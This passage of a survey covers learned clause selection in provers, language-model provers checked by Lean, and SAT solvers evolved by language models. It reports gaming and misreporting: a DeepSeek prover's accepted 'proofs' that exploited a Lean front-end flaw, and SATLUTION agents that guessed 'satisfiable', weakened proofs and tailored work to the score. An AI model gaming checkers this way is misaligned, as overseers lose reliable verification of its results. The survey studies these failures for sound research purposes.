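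As with ENIGMA, the gain shrank in a portfolio. After 20 days of searching for strategies on TPTP, unguided strategies covered 12,720 problems. Adding guided strategies raised that by 4 per cent, to 13,247. At 12 seconds, the combined schedule had solved 12 per cent more problems than the unguided one, so the main benefit in a large portfolio is finding proofs sooner. The networks had trained on the same TPTP problems, so gains on new ones could be smaller.

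Learned selection can also replace hand-designed restrictions. Vampire normally limits which clauses it may combine, to avoid generating too many consequences. Without those limits, it solved 40 per cent of TPTP, compared with 55 per cent for the default. After training, the unrestricted version solved 61 per cent, although the default with its own trained network solved 70 per cent.

### What a learned selector can and cannot break

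A bad selector cannot make a saturation prover accept a false theorem, because each new clause follows from the clauses that produced it, however they were chosen. Leaving out axioms is also safe in this sense, since anything that follows from some of the axioms follows from all of them. In the backtracking example, skipping a branch could produce a false "unsatisfiable". By contrast, throwing away a clause in a saturation prover can only make it miss a contradiction. If the prover then runs out of clauses, it could wrongly conclude that no proof exists.

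Completeness is easier to lose. Suppose a selector always prefers clauses of the form "n is even" to the clause "4 is not even". The prover derives that 6, 8, 10 and so on are even, and never picks the clause it needs, even though it hasn't discarded it. The usual protection is to pick the oldest clause every so often, so that every clause is eventually picked. ENIGMA can keep this protection when it leaves half of the choices to E's own rules. The new Vampire selector ranks all clauses by the network's score alone, which gives no such guarantee. Kaliszyk and colleagues deliberately gave up completeness in rlCoP and relied on learning to steer the search away from endless branches.

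Later versions of ENIGMA also predict which pairs of clauses are not worth combining. Because the prediction may be wrong, the system puts the resulting clauses in a "freezer" and takes them out if the prover runs out of other clauses to process. In one search for a 359-step proof about the rational numbers in an interval, it froze 133,869 of about 400,000 clauses.

Losing completeness matters less when a prover runs for only seconds, because completeness guarantees a proof only given unlimited time. Provers also give up completeness without any learning. When Chvalovský and colleagues searched for five strong Vampire strategies on TPTP, all five used settings that do not guarantee completeness.

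Soundness does not protect against bad axioms. *Theorem Proving in Large Formal Mathematics as an Emerging AI Field* (2012) recalls, in a discussion of consistency, that MaLARea once quickly solved every problem in a set exported from Isabelle, including some that were supposed to be hard. Contradictory axioms imply everything, so a system that learns which axioms give quick proofs will tend to select contradictory ones, and the resulting proofs would be valid but worthless.

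### Programs for integer sequences

Thibault Gauthier and Urban applied a similar loop to a task where the test is weaker than a proof. The task is to find programs that generate the sequences in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), such as the primes and the Fibonacci numbers. The encyclopedia listed 351,663 sequences in March 2022. The system described in *Learning Program Synthesis for Integer Sequences from Scratch* (2022) first builds random programs in a small language and checks whether their output appears in the encyclopedia. It keeps the smallest program for each sequence and trains a neural network on those programs. The network then guides the next round of program building. The system found programs for 27,987 sequences without being given any example programs.

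*Alien Coding* (2023) replaced the network with one that translates a sequence into a program, much as other networks translate between languages, and the total passed 78,000. The paper follows runs of 190 and 500 rounds, far longer than any of the prover experiments, and the curves plateau. *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch* (2025) reports that the total had passed 130,000 by March 2025. People redesigned the system along the way, so the rise from 27,987 to 130,000 did not come from a single unchanged loop.

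The system accepts a program if its output matches the terms listed in the encyclopedia, but every entry lists only finitely many, so a match does not prove that the program is right about the next term. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 could continue with 32 if each term doubles the last, or with 31 if the terms count the maximum number of regions created by drawing chords between points on a circle. Preferring small programs reduces the risk, because a short program has little room to store a list of answers, but when *Alien Coding* tested programs on 100 further terms, some of them failed.

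Proof can also settle whether two different programs that the loop finds for the same sequence always agree. The loop often finds such pairs, and Gauthier, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Benchmark for Inductive Theorem Provers*, turned 29,687 of them into proof problems. Many of the proofs need induction, which means showing that a property holds for the first number and that, if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Finding the right property is often the hard part.

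*Learning Conjecturing from Scratch* trains a network to suggest these properties. The solver Z3 then tries to complete the proof, and each success becomes training data for the next round. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. The loop solved 5,565 of 16,197 problems, while cvc5, Vampire or Z3 solved 2,265 in 60 seconds, but the loop had many more attempts at each problem. Even if two programs are proved to always agree, both could depart from the intended sequence at the same later term.

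## Language-model provers and the proof checker Lean

The provers in the last section could pick a useless clause, but every clause they derived followed from earlier ones. A language model, however, can write false steps, so its proofs need a checker. Most recent systems use Lean, a programming language in which people write mathematics for a computer to check.

### What Lean guarantees

Lean has a large front end and a small kernel. The front end translates what a person or a model writes into a complete proof in Lean's underlying logic. It does this by running tactics, small programs that search for a missing piece of a proof. The kernel then checks every step of the result. A faulty tactic can waste time, but the kernel should reject any invalid proof it produces.

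This theorem has a one-word proof:

```
theorem small (n : ℕ) (h : n < 3) : n - 3 = 0 := by omega
```

In plain English, the theorem is that if n is a natural number less than 3, then n − 3 = 0. The word "omega" calls an arithmetic tactic, which builds a proof that the kernel accepts. The theorem is true in Lean because the natural numbers include no negatives, and Lean defines subtraction on them so that any result that would fall below zero becomes zero. With natural numbers, 1 − 3 is therefore 0 in Lean, although most people would expect −2.

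Lean's kernel guarantees that a proof fits the statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found, for example, that this rule had changed the meaning of several problems in widely used test sets.

### Expert iteration

A language-model prover can learn from its successes much as ENIGMA did. The usual method, expert iteration, repeats four steps:

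1. The model writes many attempted proofs of problems it has not yet solved.
2. Lean checks each attempt.
3. The researchers add the accepted proofs to the training data and retrain the model.
4. The retrained model tries the problems that remain.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train a model with 671 billion parameters. A model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, so the researchers had a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, sketch a proof as a chain of smaller claims, with the proof of each claim left blank. A prover with 7 billion parameters then tried the claims one at a time. When it proved all of them, the pieces made a complete proof of a problem it had failed to solve in one go. The researchers trained the large model on hundreds of these proofs, each joined to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, to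 teach it to plan in ordinary language before writing Lean code.

Reinforcement learning followed. At each step the model attempted 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, or 8,192 in total. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not.

Ren and colleagues report success rates by the number of attempts at each problem, not by round of training, so we cannot tell from their figures whether later rounds brought smaller gains, as they did for ENIGMA. On the 244 competition mathematics problems in the miniF2F test set, their large model solved 61.9 per cent with one attempt, 82.4 per cent with 32 and 88.9 per cent with 8,192. Most of the gain came from the first 31 extra attempts. Kimina-Prover, a model with 72 billion parameters, had reached 80.7 per cent with 8,192 attempts. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes it as mixing ordinary reasoning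 with Lean code.

A proof with written reasoning averaged about 6,750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so 8,192 attempts at one problem come to about 55 million tokens. Longer reasoning was a better use of tokens than more attempts. With reasoning, 32 attempts per problem solved 82.4 per cent of problems using about 216,000 tokens each, while 1,024 attempts without reasoning solved 76.7 per cent using about 780,000 tokens per problem.

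On PutnamBench, which collects problems from a hard competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, the large model solved only 49 of 658. Its training loop also used outside input, with DeepSeek-V3 supplying the sketches and the researchers adding new problems.

### AlphaProof and provers that write their own problems

Expert iteration needs a large supply of problems at the right level of difficulty. AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, gets them by translating problems from ordinary language into Lean statements. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one network that does the translation and another that learns to prove the statements by the method behind the game-playing program AlphaZero, again with a reward of 1 or 0. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the training set held 80 million problems. A wrong translation does limited harm because, if the resulting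 statement is provable, proving it is still valid practice.

For a very hard problem, AlphaProof generates variants and trains on those alone before trying the original again, which improves its search for that one problem. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, and this gave AI its first medal-level result there. DeepSeek's smaller claims similarly give the model easier statements to prove on the way to the target.

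Translation still relies on problems that people have written. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) explained why a fixed set eventually stops being useful. Suppose a prover trains on 100 ordinary theorems and Goldbach's conjecture, the open claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Training can produce a prover that handles all 100 theorems, but the conjecture is so much harder that no small change to the prover then makes a visible difference. The paper proposed having the prover generate new statements as well as proofs.

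Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (STP, 2025) uses one language model both to write conjectures and to prove them. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026), the model learns to write conjectures that it can currently only just prove. As it becomes a better prover, its conjectures can become harder. An earlier system, Minimo, learned both tasks without starting from a pretrained language model.

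Self-play might produce compounding gains, because a gain in proving also changes the problems used for the next gain, but the published results are modest. With 25,600 attempts per problem, STP solved 67.6 per cent of miniF2F's test problems, while Goedel-Prover, a model of the same size that did not write its own conjectures, solved 64.7 per cent. The two models also differed in their training data, so self-play may not account for the whole gap. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports two weaknesses in STP: its conjectures tended to cluster in a few topics even when it started from varied examples, and the constantly changing training data made learning unstable. A model could meet its own standard of difficulty by writing thousands of slightly harder variants of one algebra problem, without getting closer to proving a hard open problem such as Goldbach's conjecture.

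### False proofs that the kernel never checked

Lean's verification eliminates hallucinations only if the proof reaches Lean's kernel, and in 2025 some of DeepSeek's proofs did not. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* describes the verification as eliminating hallucinations completely, which is true only under this condition.

Lean users can write "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof, and Lean accepts the file with a warning. A tactic called "apply?" searches Lean's library for a theorem that would complete the current step. If it finds none, it inserts a hidden "sorry" so that the user can keep working. In Lean 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, a particular error in how the proof handled types could then make Lean stop before it passed the theorem to the kernel or issued the warning. Lean reported no problem, so DeepSeek's software counted the proof as correct.

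Lean users worked this out within days in Jiang's thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025). Jason Rute, who works on machine learning for theorem proving, summarised their findings in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (2025). The flaw was in the front end, not the kernel, and affected at least three proofs, one from miniF2F and two from PutnamBench. The miniF2F proof was in the validation set, so it did not count towards the 88.9 per cent on the test set. Ammanamanchi and colleagues confirm the count of three and report that Lean's developers fixed the flaw in version 4.20.0. DeepSeek corrected its results in the second version of its paper, according to *Prover Agent* (2025).

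The first version of the paper presented the pattern as a discovery. Without written reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 PutnamBench problems in 1,024 attempts, while the model almost a hundred times its size solved 16. When both models reasoned first, the small one solved 11 and the large one solved 49. Ren and colleagues noticed that the small model often used certain commands about the sizes of sets and suggested that reinforcement learning had taught it a new skill. Rute pointed out that these commands are a way to trigger the type error.

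The thread's members disagreed about whether the model had learned to exploit the flaw. Rute first thought it had. Thomas Zhu doubted that the type error was deliberate, but noted that a model could learn the trick after writing "apply?" just once. Rute then wondered why the model had not used "apply?" everywhere, since it could "prove" almost anything. Leni Aniva suggested that training had stopped before the habit spread. Nobody in the discussion had the training records needed to settle the question. In expert iteration, however, the model is trained to imitate each false proof that passes the check, so an error in the checking software affects what the prover learns. This counts as evaluator gaming whether or not the model had any representation of the flaw.

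A second check can repeat the first one's mistake. In the thread, Auguste Poiroux ran all of DeepSeek's released miniF2F proofs through the same version of Lean and at first reported no problems. Pietro Monticone then spotted the unfinished proof by its use of "apply?".

A better test is to have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, and a hidden "sorry" normally shows up as a fourth. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) applied this test to another proof by DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and found the extra axiom, even though the proof had compiled without errors. Rute explained that the three original proofs would have failed the test just as visibly, but for a different reason, since Lean had no record that the theorems existed. Lean's separate re-checking program, lean4checker, would have missed them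 on its own because it examines only the theorems Lean has recorded.

Members of the thread also found a gap in the audit. A 2025 test version of Lean listed no axioms for a deliberately unfinished "proof" of a contradiction. The kernel had still not accepted the proof, and Lean rejected another theorem that used the result. One member recommended that laboratories build the strictest available check into training, which takes more computing time but avoids training a model on false proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the same advice.

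### Bugs in the kernel

The DeepSeek proofs bypassed Lean's kernel. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs in the kernel itself, either of which made it possible to prove a contradiction, and therefore any statement.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.32.1, exploiting it required hostile code to run in the same process as the kernel, where such code already had simpler ways to cheat. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from an untrusted source.

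The second was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Mathematicians believe this is true, but nobody had proved or disproved it. Kumar's file contained no "sorry". It relied on the kernel's failure to check part of a complicated kind of data definition, and comparator accepted it too. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July. The developers had a fix ready an hour later, according to a post-mortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

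Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that a second, independent checker called nanoda also accepted the false disproof. A separately written checker is meant to avoid sharing the kernel's mistakes, and nanoda did not share this one. According to the Lean notes for version 4.32.2, it had a different bug, and Kumar had written a proof that exploited both. Two checkers give good protection against accidental errors but less against someone who studies both.

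Another case followed in September, described in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The security company made Lean display a check mark beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The fault was in a basic function for cutting up strings, outside the kernel, and affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The company's researchers came across it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

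In all three cases, people were looking for faults, rather than provers finding them by chance in training. But a training loop that rewards any accepted proof also rewards proofs that exploit faults in the checker, and these cases suggest that current models are good at finding such faults. One advantage of a certificate is that anyone can run an old proof through a repaired kernel to see whether it still passes.

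### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even a flawless kernel would not catch a mistranslated problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an Olympiad problem about an endless repeating word made of the letters a and b. In the original, N was the length of the shortest block whose repetition gives the word. The Lean version required that no shift of fewer than N places leave the word unchanged. But a shift of zero places always leaves it unchanged, so the requirement was impossible to meet. Since anything follows from an impossible assumption, a prover could "solve" the problem in a line or two, and the kernel would be right to accept the proof.

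To see how common such faults are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for typical mistakes and ran them on 13 versions of five well-known test sets, about 10,000 problems. The programs raised 4,833 warnings. For 398, Lean could confirm a serious fault, such as a counterexample to the statement or contradictory assumptions. Several versions overlap, so these counts are not error rates. More than half of the confirmed faults, 208, came from ProverBench, the test set that DeepSeek released with its prover. Most of those involved an assumed axiom or an unfinished proof, which a prover might be able to use as if it were established.

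Mistranslation can raise or lower a score. The researchers corrected 20 faulty statements that had been impossible to prove, and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter prover, which had solved none of the originals, solved 3 of the corrected versions. Statements that are too weak raise scores, and when other researchers repaired the weak statements in a test set called ProofNet, the provers' scores fell. Mistranslation also affects results outside test sets. In late 2025 Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, proved the Lean version of problem 124 in a collection by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version turned out to be easier than the question Erdős had meant to ask, and nobody had noticed until the prover found a trivial proof.

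Programs can do some of this comparison. If a trusted person has already written the statement in Lean, a program can confirm that the submitted proof is of exactly that statement. Comparing a Lean statement with ordinary prose is harder. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked language models to make this comparison on 92 problems with known answers. GPT-5.2 caught 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of its warnings were correct. It is therefore useful for deciding which statements a mathematician should read, but not reliable enough to replace the mathematician.

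### The open problems of late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the focus moved from test sets and competitions to research mathematics. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, produced by an internal version of its model Claude. OpenAI released its own proof less than four hours later.

The conjecture compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, the two formulas also have the same terms and differ only in their plus and minus signs. According to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026), the determinant is quick to compute, but every known method of computing the permanent using only addition and multiplication takes work that keeps doubling as the table grows. Both new papers give proofs, checked in Lean,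 that no such method can be efficient. In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 张 (2026) reports that Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, judged that the work went far beyond earlier mathematical techniques.

Claude's paper is 70 pages long. Its Lean version has roughly 73,000 lines in 324 files, according to Faisal (2026) in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. OpenAI's Lean version has about 440,000 lines and takes a different approach, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Checking that much logic by hand would take a very long time, but with Lean, a mathematician needs to read only the final theorem and the definitions behind it. By 25 November, two days after the release, no mathematician had done this reading for Claude's proof, according to Naru News.

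That reading still takes care. Claude's paper covers every field, meaning every number system with the usual rules of arithmetic. In some fields 1 + 1 = 0, which makes plus and minus the same and the permanent equal to the determinant. The permanent is then easy to compute, and 新智元 notes that the proof therefore has to use a different formula. A Lean theorem stating that the permanent is hard to compute in every field would be false, and one that excluded these fields without saying so would prove less than the paper's title claims.

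A mismatch of this kind came up a month earlier. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three alternatives in each clause, needs exponential time. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that the theorem in OpenAI's Lean file was weaker than the one it had announced. Anthropic's paper states that AI models compared its Lean proof with the proof printed in the paper.

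These results are strong evidence that a fixed checker does not limit how good the search can become. The models of 2026 proved far harder theorems than those of 2025 under the same standard of proof. The results are weaker evidence about self-improvement, because we can't tell from a finished proof how much of the model's skill came from training on Lean's feedback. Lean may not have guided the search either. According to 张, Claude worked out its proof of VP ≠ VNP, wrote the paper and turned the proof into Lean code. If it worked in that order, Lean only confirmed an existing proof, whereas in expert iteration Lean's feedback determines what the model learns next.

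## SAT solvers whose heuristics are written by language models

The language models in the last section wrote proofs. A language model can also write the search program, which then runs without the model. SAT solvers suit this approach because the best ones are open source, many of their heuristics fit in short functions, and a checker can test every answer they give.

### Clause learning and the heuristics it needs

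The standard way for a SAT solver to learn from its dead ends is conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. The five clauses from the first section show how it works:

(a or b), (a or not b), (not a or c), (not a or not c), (d or e)

Suppose the solver makes d true and then a false. The first clause, (a or b), then forces b to be true, which makes the second clause, (a or not b), fail. To find the cause, the solver combines the two clauses. If a is false, no value of b satisfies both, so a has to be true. The solver adds this as a new clause with a single entry, (a).

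The new clause doesn't mention d, so a CDCL solver undoes the choice of d as well as the latest choice, whereas plain backtracking would undo only the latest. The clause (a) now makes a true, the third clause forces c to be true, and the fourth clause fails. No choice remains to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The solver has reached two dead ends, compared with four for plain backtracking after the same poor start with d.

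A CDCL solver needs a heuristic to choose which variable to branch on. Most solvers pick the unassigned variable with the highest activity score, which rises with each conflict that involves the variable. Each increase is slightly larger than the one before, so recent conflicts count for more. When the scores grow too large to store, the solver divides them all by the same factor.

Another heuristic determines when the solver restarts, which means abandoning all its current choices but keeping the learned clauses and activity scores. Restarting often helps because the solver made its earliest choices when it had the least information about the formula.

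Solvers also need a rule for deleting learned clauses. A long run can produce millions of them, and each one slows down unit propagation, so the solver regularly deletes those that look least useful. Solvers commonly judge usefulness by literal block distance (LBD). Each choice the solver makes opens a new level of the search, and LBD counts the different levels at which the variables in a clause got their values. Clauses with a low LBD tend to be more useful.

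Restarting and deleting learned clauses are as safe for soundness as branching, because learned clauses follow from the original ones and deleting them doesn't change the problem. They can make the solver incomplete, however, since a solver that restarts too often and deletes too many clauses may repeat the same work forever.

### Checking an "unsatisfiable" answer

The clauses a solver learns can also serve as its proof. In the standard format, DRAT, the solver writes each learned clause to a file in order. The checker tests a clause by assuming it is false and applying unit propagation. If this makes another clause false, the new clause must hold.

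The example's proof needs only two lines. The first is the clause (a), and the second is the empty clause, which can never hold because it has no alternatives.

1. To test (a), the checker assumes that a is false. The first clause forces b to be true, and the second clause fails. The checker accepts (a) and adds it to the formula.
2. The empty clause has nothing in it to assume false, so the checker just propagates. The clause (a) makes a true, the third clause forces c to be true, and the fourth clause fails. The checker has reached a contradiction without assuming anything, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

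The file can also list the clauses the solver deleted, so that the checker can drop them and run faster. Dropping a clause can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, so this can't make the verdict wrong.

DRAT also allows a solver to add some clauses that do not follow from the others, as long as they can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. In the example, no clause contains "not d", so the solver may add the clause (d). Any assignment that satisfies the formula still satisfies it if d is changed to true.

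Real proofs can be enormous. The 2025 SAT Competition gave solvers 5,000 seconds per problem and checking programs 45,000 (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025). If the checker ran out of time, the problem counted as unsolved. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) explains that one program fills in details the solver left out, and a second, formally verified program checks the completed proof. A bug in the first program can therefore make a valid proof fail the check but should not get an invalid one accepted. The competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* disqualify a solver for a single wrong answer or wrong certificate.

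### Rewriting one function at a time

The first systems let a language model change only a few heuristics. The code of a leading solver such as Kissat is hundreds of thousands of tokens long, more than the models of the time could read at once, and its parts depend heavily on one another. Yiwen Sun at Fudan University and colleagues therefore built their first system, AutoSAT, around simpler solvers whose heuristics are separate functions. The 2026 journal version of *AutoSAT* reports that the system beat MiniSat, a classic small solver, on 12 of 19 sets of problems, and Kissat on 4. Both comparisons include versions of the rival solver with tuned parameters.

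Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe their second system, AutoModSAT, in *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*. It modifies ModSAT, a solver with seven replaceable functions. A preliminary search picks out the functions worth changing for a given set of problems. The model DeepSeek-V3 then writes new versions, other agents evaluate and repair the code, and the system keeps the versions that make the solver faster. Each search was limited to 50 requests to the model.

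One of the resulting restart rules keeps two running averages of LBD, one for recent conflicts and one over a longer period. If the recent average is more than 1.2 times the longer one, the solver restarts completely. If the ratio is between 1 and 1.2, it undoes only some of its choices. Sun and colleagues warn that the model produced such constants and that nobody can explain their values. They also found that the function stores data in a way that could cause errors if several copies of the solver ran inside one program.

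Sun and colleagues scored solvers by PAR-2, the SAT Competition's measure. It is the average running time, with each unsolved problem counted as twice the time limit, so lower is better. Across 11 sets of problems, AutoModSAT scored on average about 40 per cent better than ModSAT and over 30 per cent better than the leading solvers Kissat and CaDiCaL. It also beat parameter-tuned versions of both on 8 of the 11 sets. But on a puzzle set called Zamkeller, tuned Kissat won easily, mainly because the tuner had turned off two steps that simplify the formula. The model could not control those steps through AutoModSAT's seven functions.

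These solvers are specialised. In further tests they worked well on new problems of the same kind but, as Sun and colleagues had expected, not reliably on other kinds. The main track of the SAT Competition is a harder test because it uses hundreds of problems from many sources.

### The winner in 2025

AE-Kissat-MAB, by Hang Ding, Mao Luo and colleagues, won the main track in 2025. "MAB" stands for multi-armed bandit, a method for choosing repeatedly among options of uncertain value by trying each one, recording the results and increasingly favouring those that have performed well. Other researchers had already added a bandit to Kissat to choose between two branching heuristics at restarts.

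*A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes using three language models to rewrite parts of Kissat over many rounds of an evolutionary search. DeepSeek-R1 analysed strategies, ChatGPT-4.5 proposed new ones and Claude 3.7 wrote the code. The team entered three solvers, each changed mainly in one function. AE-Kissat-bump changed how fast activity scores rise, AE-Kissat-rescale changed how the solver scales them down, and AE-Kissat-MAB changed the bandit that runs at restarts.

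In the official results, AE-Kissat-MAB finished ahead of Kissat-public, the entry by Kissat's own developers:

| Solver | Satisfiable problems solved | Unsatisfiable problems solved | Total | PAR-2 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE-Kissat-MAB | 173 | 154 | 327 | 2,265 |
| Kissat-public | 163 | 158 | 321 | 2,423 |

AE-Kissat-MAB won because of its results on the satisfiable problems, where its PAR-2 score was about half that of Kissat-public. It solved four fewer unsatisfiable problems than Kissat-public and seven fewer than CaDiCaL, which came first in that category. With 400 problems and a limit of 5,000 seconds, each unsolved problem adds 25 seconds to the average. Six fewer unsolved problems therefore lower the average by 150 seconds, nearly the whole difference between the two scores.

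The result shows that a heuristic evolved by language models can win against strong competition on problems from many sources. It is harder to tell how much the models contributed, because AE-Kissat-MAB started from a version of Kissat with a hand-written bandit, and the official results include no unmodified copy of that version. The other two entries started from standard Kissat, and neither reached the overall top three, though AE-Kissat-bump came third on unsatisfiable problems. The bandit may therefore account for a good share of the win.

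### SATLUTION: evolving a whole solver

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system from Nvidia that gives language models far more freedom. They can edit every file of a solver, including its build instructions. The researchers started the system with five solvers that had done well in the 2024 competition. The agents could combine ideas from the five, but they could not run several solvers side by side.

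SATLUTION uses two Claude models, one to plan and one to write code. Over 70 rounds, it repeated these steps:

1. The planning agent studies the code, scores and failures of earlier rounds. It writes down what it wants to change and why that should help.
2. The coding agent edits the solver.
3. The system compiles the solver and runs it on 115 easy formulas, looking for crashes and obviously wrong answers.
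4. The system runs the solver on harder problems with known answers. It tests every satisfying assignment against the formula and sends every proof of unsatisfiability to a DRAT checker.
5. A solver that passes both stages of testing runs on all 400 problems from the 2024 competition, spread over a large computer cluster.
6. The system updates its written rules with lessons from the round. If the new solver beats the current champion, it replaces it.

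At first, the researchers checked the answers only at the end of a full benchmark run, so every faulty solver wasted at least an hour and a half. Faulty runs also gave the agents misleading scores to learn from. The researchers added the early tests after these problems.

Progress was fastest in the first 5 to 10 rounds, when the agents combined the strengths of the five original solvers. Later gains were smaller. At about round 50, SATLUTION's solver overtook AE-Kissat-MAB on the 2024 problems, which it was training on. During the run, 11 versions crashed on some problems, 4 gave wrong answers or invalid proofs, and 9 were much slower than before. The tests caught these versions, and the system did not build on them.

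The 2025 competition problems were a held-out test, because SATLUTION had received no feedback from them. Yu and colleagues ran the solvers on their own computers, where SATLUTION's best three solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 400 problems, compared with 334 for AE-Kissat-MAB and 331 for Kissat-public. Both rivals did better on these machines than in the contest, where they solved 327 and 321, so comparing 347 with the official 327 would overstate the lead. On equal hardware, the lead over AE-Kissat-MAB was 13 problems, or about 4 per cent. If the researchers picked their three best solvers by their 2025 scores, that choice would account for a little of the lead.

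Language models had helped to write AE-Kissat-MAB, the first-place solver of 2025, so Yu and colleagues are wrong to include it among the "human-designed winners" that SATLUTION beat. Later in the same paper, they call it an "evolved solver". SATLUTION also beat the runner-up, which came from Kissat's developers, by 16 problems.

The agents' changes came to almost 13,000 lines of C and C++. Several of the changes added more bandits. One of these controls vivification, a step that shortens clauses by removing unnecessary entries. Aggressive vivification helped on unsatisfiable problems but slowed the solver on satisfiable ones, so the bandit adjusts how aggressive it is during a run. Yu and colleagues could not say how much each change contributed, because the new parts depended on each other too much to test separately.

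### The rules that SATLUTION rewrites

SATLUTION's rulebase is a set of text files that both agents must follow. The researchers wrote the first version, which contained basic knowledge about SAT solving and required a proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer. It also banned guesses and any trick aimed at particular benchmark problems.

After each round, scripts analyzed the errors and proposed new rules. For example, if a version contained code to predict the answer and stop early, the system could add that pattern, with a sample of the code, to a list of forbidden patterns. Another script checked later versions against the list before they reached the benchmark.

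The agents did badly without the researchers' original rules. In a preliminary run of 20 rounds without them, 7 rounds failed and 8 produced much slower solvers. Some versions declared formulas satisfiable based on a guess, and others weakened the proofs. Agents given only rules they had written themselves also did consistently worse. The full run, which used the original rules, had 24 failures and slowdowns in 70 rounds, many of which tested two versions. But the researchers had improved other parts of the system by then, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

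The ban on tricks for particular problems guards against memorized answers, which no checker can detect. A solver could store satisfying assignments for all the satisfiable benchmark problems and print them on request. Every certificate would be valid and the score would be excellent, but the solver would be no better at solving new problems. A held-out test can catch this kind of evaluator gaming, which is one reason the 2025 results are more convincing than the 2024 ones.

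The researchers also withheld the PAR-2 score from the agents until round 33 to keep them from tailoring the solver to the competition's formula. Until then, the main measure was the number of problems solved, and the agents concentrated on unsatisfiable problems. Once they had PAR-2 and more detailed timings, they turned to speeding up the solver on satisfiable ones. Yu and colleagues calculated that satisfiable problems carry slightly more weight in the PAR-2 score. The agents apparently adapted to whatever score they received, although no rule told them to favour either kind of problem.

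SATLUTION's loop was partly closed because earlier rounds changed the rulebase, which is part of the improver since it guides the search for changes. The Claude models did not change. Nobody has tested whether the accumulated rules sped up later improvements. A test could run SATLUTION twice from the five original solvers, once with the first rulebase and once with the final one, and compare the progress under equal budgets.

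People also helped make the improvements. Despite the word "autonomous" in the paper's title, Yu and colleagues say the system often struggled when it ran entirely by itself. They stepped in to deal with wrong answers and memory errors, and in later rounds they suggested the broad ideas and left the agents to carry them out. They had also built the testing and scoring programs by hand. The later rounds are therefore poor evidence of compounding, because the outside help changed.

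Using the language models cost $1,938. Testing the solvers took about 90,000 processor hours, which Yu and colleagues price at $9,000 to $13,500, so testing cost several times as much as the language models. These figures exclude the researchers' time.

### Separate prizes in 2026

SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* lists separate 2026 awards in each track for the best AI-generated solver and the best AI-tuned solver. These solvers had to follow the same rules as the others, including those on certificates, but could not win the regular prizes.

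机器之心's *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (2026) reports that a team from Huawei and Huazhong University of Science and Technology won the AI award for satisfiable problems in the parallel track. Their system uses language models to evolve a solver's entire code. It records which changes worked on which kinds of problem and reuses pieces of code that have passed its tests. Like SATLUTION's rulebase, this record could make later rounds more productive, but the largely promotional article gives no figures for that or for the number of problems solved.

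According to the article, AI-tuned solvers also had to beat the best solver made without AI to win an award. The official description of the tracks doesn't mention this condition and offers an award to the best AI-tuned solver in each track. The award alone is therefore weak evidence that the Huawei solver beat every regular entry.

Green and colleagues report their own win in "the SAT track", which in the competition's usual terms is the ranking on satisfiable problems. Their solver combined more than a hundred programs that coding agents wrote from scratch. The rules for AI-generated solvers made it ineligible for the regular prize as well.

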